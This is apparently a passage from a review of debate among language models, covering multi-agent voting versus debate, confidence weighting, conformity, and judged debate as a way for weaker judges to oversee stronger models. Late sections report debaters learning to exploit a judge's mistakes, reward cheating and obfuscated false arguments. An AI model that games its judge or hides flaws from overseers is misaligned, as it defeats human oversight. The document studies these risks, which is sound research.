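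Models from different companies raise a further difficulty because much of their knowledge is in their weights, and a user can't copy all of it into another model's prompt. In these experiments, each private piece is a short statement that the model has just read. A model's weights hold an enormous number of facts, and the model has no list of the ones that other models lack, so it can't reveal them all in the first round as the HiddenBench groups did. Asking each model for evidence against the leading answer could still help, because a model can answer that without identifying which of its facts are unique.

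## Debate among models that face the same question

In the hidden-profile tasks, group members can share facts that the others lack. Models that have all read the same question and documents have much less to share. If the models are copies of one another, any gain has to come from extra computation, such as when one copy detects an error in another's reasoning.

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures. In *multi-agent debate*, models revise their answers after reading one another's, and usually vote at the end. In *judged debate*, two models argue in front of a judge, who decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker model.

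### If models only count answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) analyses multi-agent debate with a simple mathematical model. Each agent (one copy of a language model) has a score for every possible answer. The probability that it gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the agent's total score. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer's score for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

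Suppose three agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. They answer independently, read all three answers and update their scores.

| Agents right in the first round | Probability | New scores (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50% |
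| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%. The same happens with any numbers. If an agent's scores add up to $S$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it reads $N$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, its expected new belief is

$$\frac{Sp+Np}{S+N}=p.$$

The expected belief therefore stays the same from round to round, which makes the belief a martingale. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read each other's answers meet this condition.

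Choi and colleagues' result is more pessimistic than the martingale property of an ideal reasoner, whose belief in the truth still rises on average. If a witness is right 70% of the time, an ideal reasoner who starts at 50% moves to 70% belief in the truth when the witness is right and to 30% when the witness is wrong, for an average of 58%. Agents that count answers the way Choi and colleagues' agents do gain less than this.

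A final vote can be slightly less accurate after such a debate than before it. In the example, a majority of the three agents is right 64.8% of the time before they talk and 64.2% after one round. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all three have reacted to the same answers, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.05. If the debate continued forever, the correlation would rise to about 0.14.

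### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate among five copies of a model, on benchmarks including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They tried three forms of debate, in which agents read everyone's answers, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to combine them. Each form ran for two, three or five rounds.

| Model | One agent | Majority vote | Best form of debate |
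|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

For Qwen, the whole difference between voting and debate comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and the debate method with the best overall score got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points when the arithmetic questions are excluded.

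The arithmetic results are also worse than we would expect from the theorem. A single Qwen agent answered 81% of these questions correctly, but the group's accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. A neutral process wouldn't normally push a group below its average member, so reading the other answers probably made the agents less accurate.

Somewhat stronger models show a similar pattern. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compared a vote over seven samples with a two-round debate among three agents in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the MATH-500 problems, one agent scored 80.0%, the vote 86.4% and the debate 74.8%, although the debate used more than twice as much text as the vote. Debate did better with GPT-4.1-mini on a set of the hardest mathematics problems, scoring 86.4% against the vote's 84.7%. But GPT-4.1-mini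 alone scored 79.8% on that set and only 73.0% on MATH-500, which includes easier problems, so marking errors may have affected some of these comparisons.

### Weighing reasons

Choi and colleagues' theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In their experiments, however, each agent read the others' full responses and could have checked the reasoning. Suppose nine agents call 8,051 a prime number and a tenth writes that it equals 83 × 97. An agent that counts answers will move towards "prime", while an agent that does the multiplication will agree with the tenth. The theorem therefore shows only that debate needs agents that can tell good reasons from bad ones, and the experiments suggest that these small models rarely could.

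Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from different premises. In their model, every response comes from some underlying interpretation of the task, which they call a latent concept. Each agent reads the other responses and uses Bayes' rule to work out which concept best explains them. They assume that:

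- the true concept gives every agent its best chance of a right answer, and makes the task itself more likely than any other concept does;
- no agent rules out any concept at the start;
- the agents' responses are independent once we fix the concept;
- at least one initial response fits the true concept better than any other.

They conclude that the outcome of the debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the initial answers.

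In a debate, a minority response can win if its evidence is strong enough. Suppose two interpretations of a problem start out equally likely. One response contains a step that is 20 times as likely under the correct interpretation, and two others are each twice as likely under the wrong one. Multiplying these factors gives odds of $20/(2\times2)=5$ to 1 for the correct interpretation, although two of the three responses favour the wrong one. If each of those two were instead five times as likely under the wrong interpretation, the odds would be 20 to 25, and the correct response would lose.

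The theorem's conclusion is also too strong as stated, since no debate can improve on a vote that is already always right. Yoa and colleagues restate the theorem with added "mild regularity conditions". The independence premise is the least realistic for language models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases. But they report that debate was more accurate than majority voting in their experiments, where models acted as judges.

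Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Identical agents that treat all answers alike gain nothing on average, while agents that can recognise a correct response can spread it to others. They therefore designed a system that starts a discussion only when it is likely to help. One agent answers alone, and the system stops if the model gave high probability to every word of its answer. Otherwise a second agent looks for mistakes, and others may offer support. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2% on MATH-500, slightly above the seven-sample vote, while generating about a fifth as much text.

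### Confidence, diversity and critique

If counting answers favours neither right nor wrong ones, giving right answers more weight should make debate useful. Choi and colleagues showed this by using the answer key to stop agents from changing a correct answer. The accuracy of five-round debates among Qwen agents then rose from about 71% to 83%. Nobody can do this in practice, so they also tried steering agents towards the majority answer. That raised accuracy to about 76%, still no better than a plain vote.

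Confidence is a more practical source of weights. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if agents weight each answer by its stated confidence, and if more confident answers are right more often, belief in the right answer rises on average. For example, if 60% of answers are right with an average confidence of 8 out of 10, and the rest are wrong with an average confidence of 5, the right answers get about 71% of the total weight. Because language models tend to be overconfident, Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to take other agents' confidence into account.

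They also tried to start debates with more diverse answers. They sampled ten answers instead of five, then picked five that included as many different answers as possible. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this increase comes from having ten attempts instead of five.

Selecting for diversity can also discard useful votes. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Five random answers would include 3.5 right ones on average, but the diverse five would include only two. Agents that only count votes would be worse off, so this method depends on agents that can recognise the right answer. Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes that having more distinct answers never hurts. In their ordinary debates, the correlation between initial diversity and the gain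 from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

| Method | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 33.5% | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 72.7% | 33.9% | 68.0% | 31.6% |
| Diverse start | 74.3% | 33.4% | 68.7% | 32.1% |
| Trained confidence | 76.9% | 35.0% | 72.0% | 35.2% |
| Both | 76.9% | 36.1% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. A diverse start alone did worse than the vote on MMLU for both models. Trained confidence helped on both tests, but the vote used untrained models, so some of the gain may come from better individual answers.

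Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, avoid this problem by comparing debate with a vote among the same trained models. They extend Choi and colleagues' model with a *private critique*, the points that an agent awards after examining the answers for itself. In the three-agent example, suppose each agent has two such points to give. If it splits them according to its current belief, the right answer gets 1.2 points on average and nothing changes. If its critique is good enough to give the right answer 1.6, the expected belief rises to

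$$\frac{3+1.6+1.8}{5+2+3}=64\%.$$

(The 1.8 is the average number of agents that give the right answer.)

To train this skill, Liu and colleagues had a model solve a mathematics problem several times, showed it two of its own solutions, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. They then tested five agents in one round of debate on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
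|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own debates | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on its own debates | 54.2% | 57.7% |

This is good evidence that debate can improve on a vote when models have learned to judge reasons. But most of the gain comes from three small sets of competition problems, and the 8B model gained only 0.2 points on MATH-500. Debate also requires a second answer from each agent. A plain vote among many more samples of the trained 8B model (32 on most of the tests) averaged 65.0%, so the results don't show that debate is the best use of extra computation.

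### Mixed groups and conformity

Debate might work better among different models than among copies of one model, since a different model could catch mistakes that the copies share. Choi and colleagues tested only a weak form of this, in which one model played roles such as doctor, programmer and lawyer. On medical questions, debate among these roles scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, debate scored 89.0%, compared with 93.7% for a vote.

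*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found modest but consistent gains in mixed teams of models that included strong reasoners. This condition makes sense, because agents that only count answers would pull the strongest member towards the weaker ones. If a model that is 90% sure of the right answer and one that is 50% sure move towards each other, the weaker one improves but the stronger one gets worse.

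Mixing different models may also help a correct minority keep its answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of three to seven models discussed which of two statements was true. In panels of similar models, members in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members in a wrong minority adopted the correct one. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, but neither discussion nor voting significantly improved the accuracy of the model panels.

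When agents give way like this, their answers become more correlated and the final vote gains less from combining them. If discussion among five agents raises their error correlation from 0.4 to 0.8, the effective number of votes falls from 1.9 to 1.2. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy tends to rise in the first rounds and then decline. They argue that each critique adds less than the one before, while the agents lose their independence by reading increasingly similar texts. Accuracy followed this pattern on three of the four tests.

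Discussion can also strengthen a shared bias. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), one model judged a piece of work and another criticised the judgment. The paper reports that biases grew sharply after the first exchange and stayed high in later rounds. Having a separate model review the judgments was safer than letting the judges debate.

### Arguing before a judge

Judged debate is meant to help someone learn from models that know more than they do and may not be trying to help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Checking a flaw is often much easier than finding one. A judge who couldn't find an error in a hundred-step proof may be able to check the step an opponent points to. Debaters trying to win have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, and the judge needs to understand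 only the point in dispute. In an early experiment with images, debaters revealed details that helped a limited judge classify each image more accurately.

Debaters need enough rounds to present their evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a formal version of debate in which each argument reveals one fact. Suppose a judge starts at even odds. Three independent facts support "yes", multiplying the odds by 4, 2 and 2, and one fact supports "no", dividing them by 8. Together, the four facts make "yes" twice as likely as "no". But if each side reveals only its best fact, a judge who considers nothing else will give "yes" a probability of 33%. The judge needs three rounds to reach the correct 67%.

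A harder problem is an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with so many steps that even the opponent can't find the wrong one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes debate rules that avoid this problem in theory. Its guarantee that true claims can win holds only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. It is not yet known whether real arguments meet this condition.

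Early experiments with language models gave the debaters evidence that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues let only the debaters read a passage, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Training debaters to be more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. But these debates gave the judges new evidence, because debaters could bring up relevant parts of the passage. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested judges who could see the same material as the debaters, and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

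Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this harder case with programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which only the proposer argues. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

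| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the largest Qwen model to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that in these successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the debate. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because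 they tested only five pairings.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. At least on tasks like these, a single independent critique seems to provide most of the benefit of a full debate with less computation.

Debate helped human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. The researchers designed the statements so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

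The result for individual judges is encouraging but modest, since random guessing would score 50%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant. Results for model judges were mixed. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

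Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced cheating for reward compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

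### When both debaters believe the same falsehood

If both debaters share a false belief, the outcome depends on whether one of them has to argue against it. A critic that is free to agree may endorse the proposer's mistake, so the judge hears no objection and may become more confident in the wrong answer. In the earlier example of two models with error rates of 20% and an error correlation of 0.36, both were wrong on about 10% of questions, so the critic would share about half of the proposer's mistakes. The critic may still catch some of these, because a model can sometimes spot an error in an answer it would have given itself.

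When both debaters share a false belief, assigning them opposite sides guarantees an objection, but one must then defend the truth without believing it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their beliefs. If the same holds for factual questions, a shared false belief would give the wrong side an advantage. None of these experiments singled out questions on which both debaters held the same false belief, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

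A model assigned to argue against its own belief may discover that the belief is wrong. If both models think 8,051 is prime, the one assigned to argue that it is composite can search for factors and find 83 and 97, which the judge can multiply to check. But if both models have learned the same wrong date for an obscure event, and neither can look it up, the model assigned to argue for the correct date has no evidence to show the judge.
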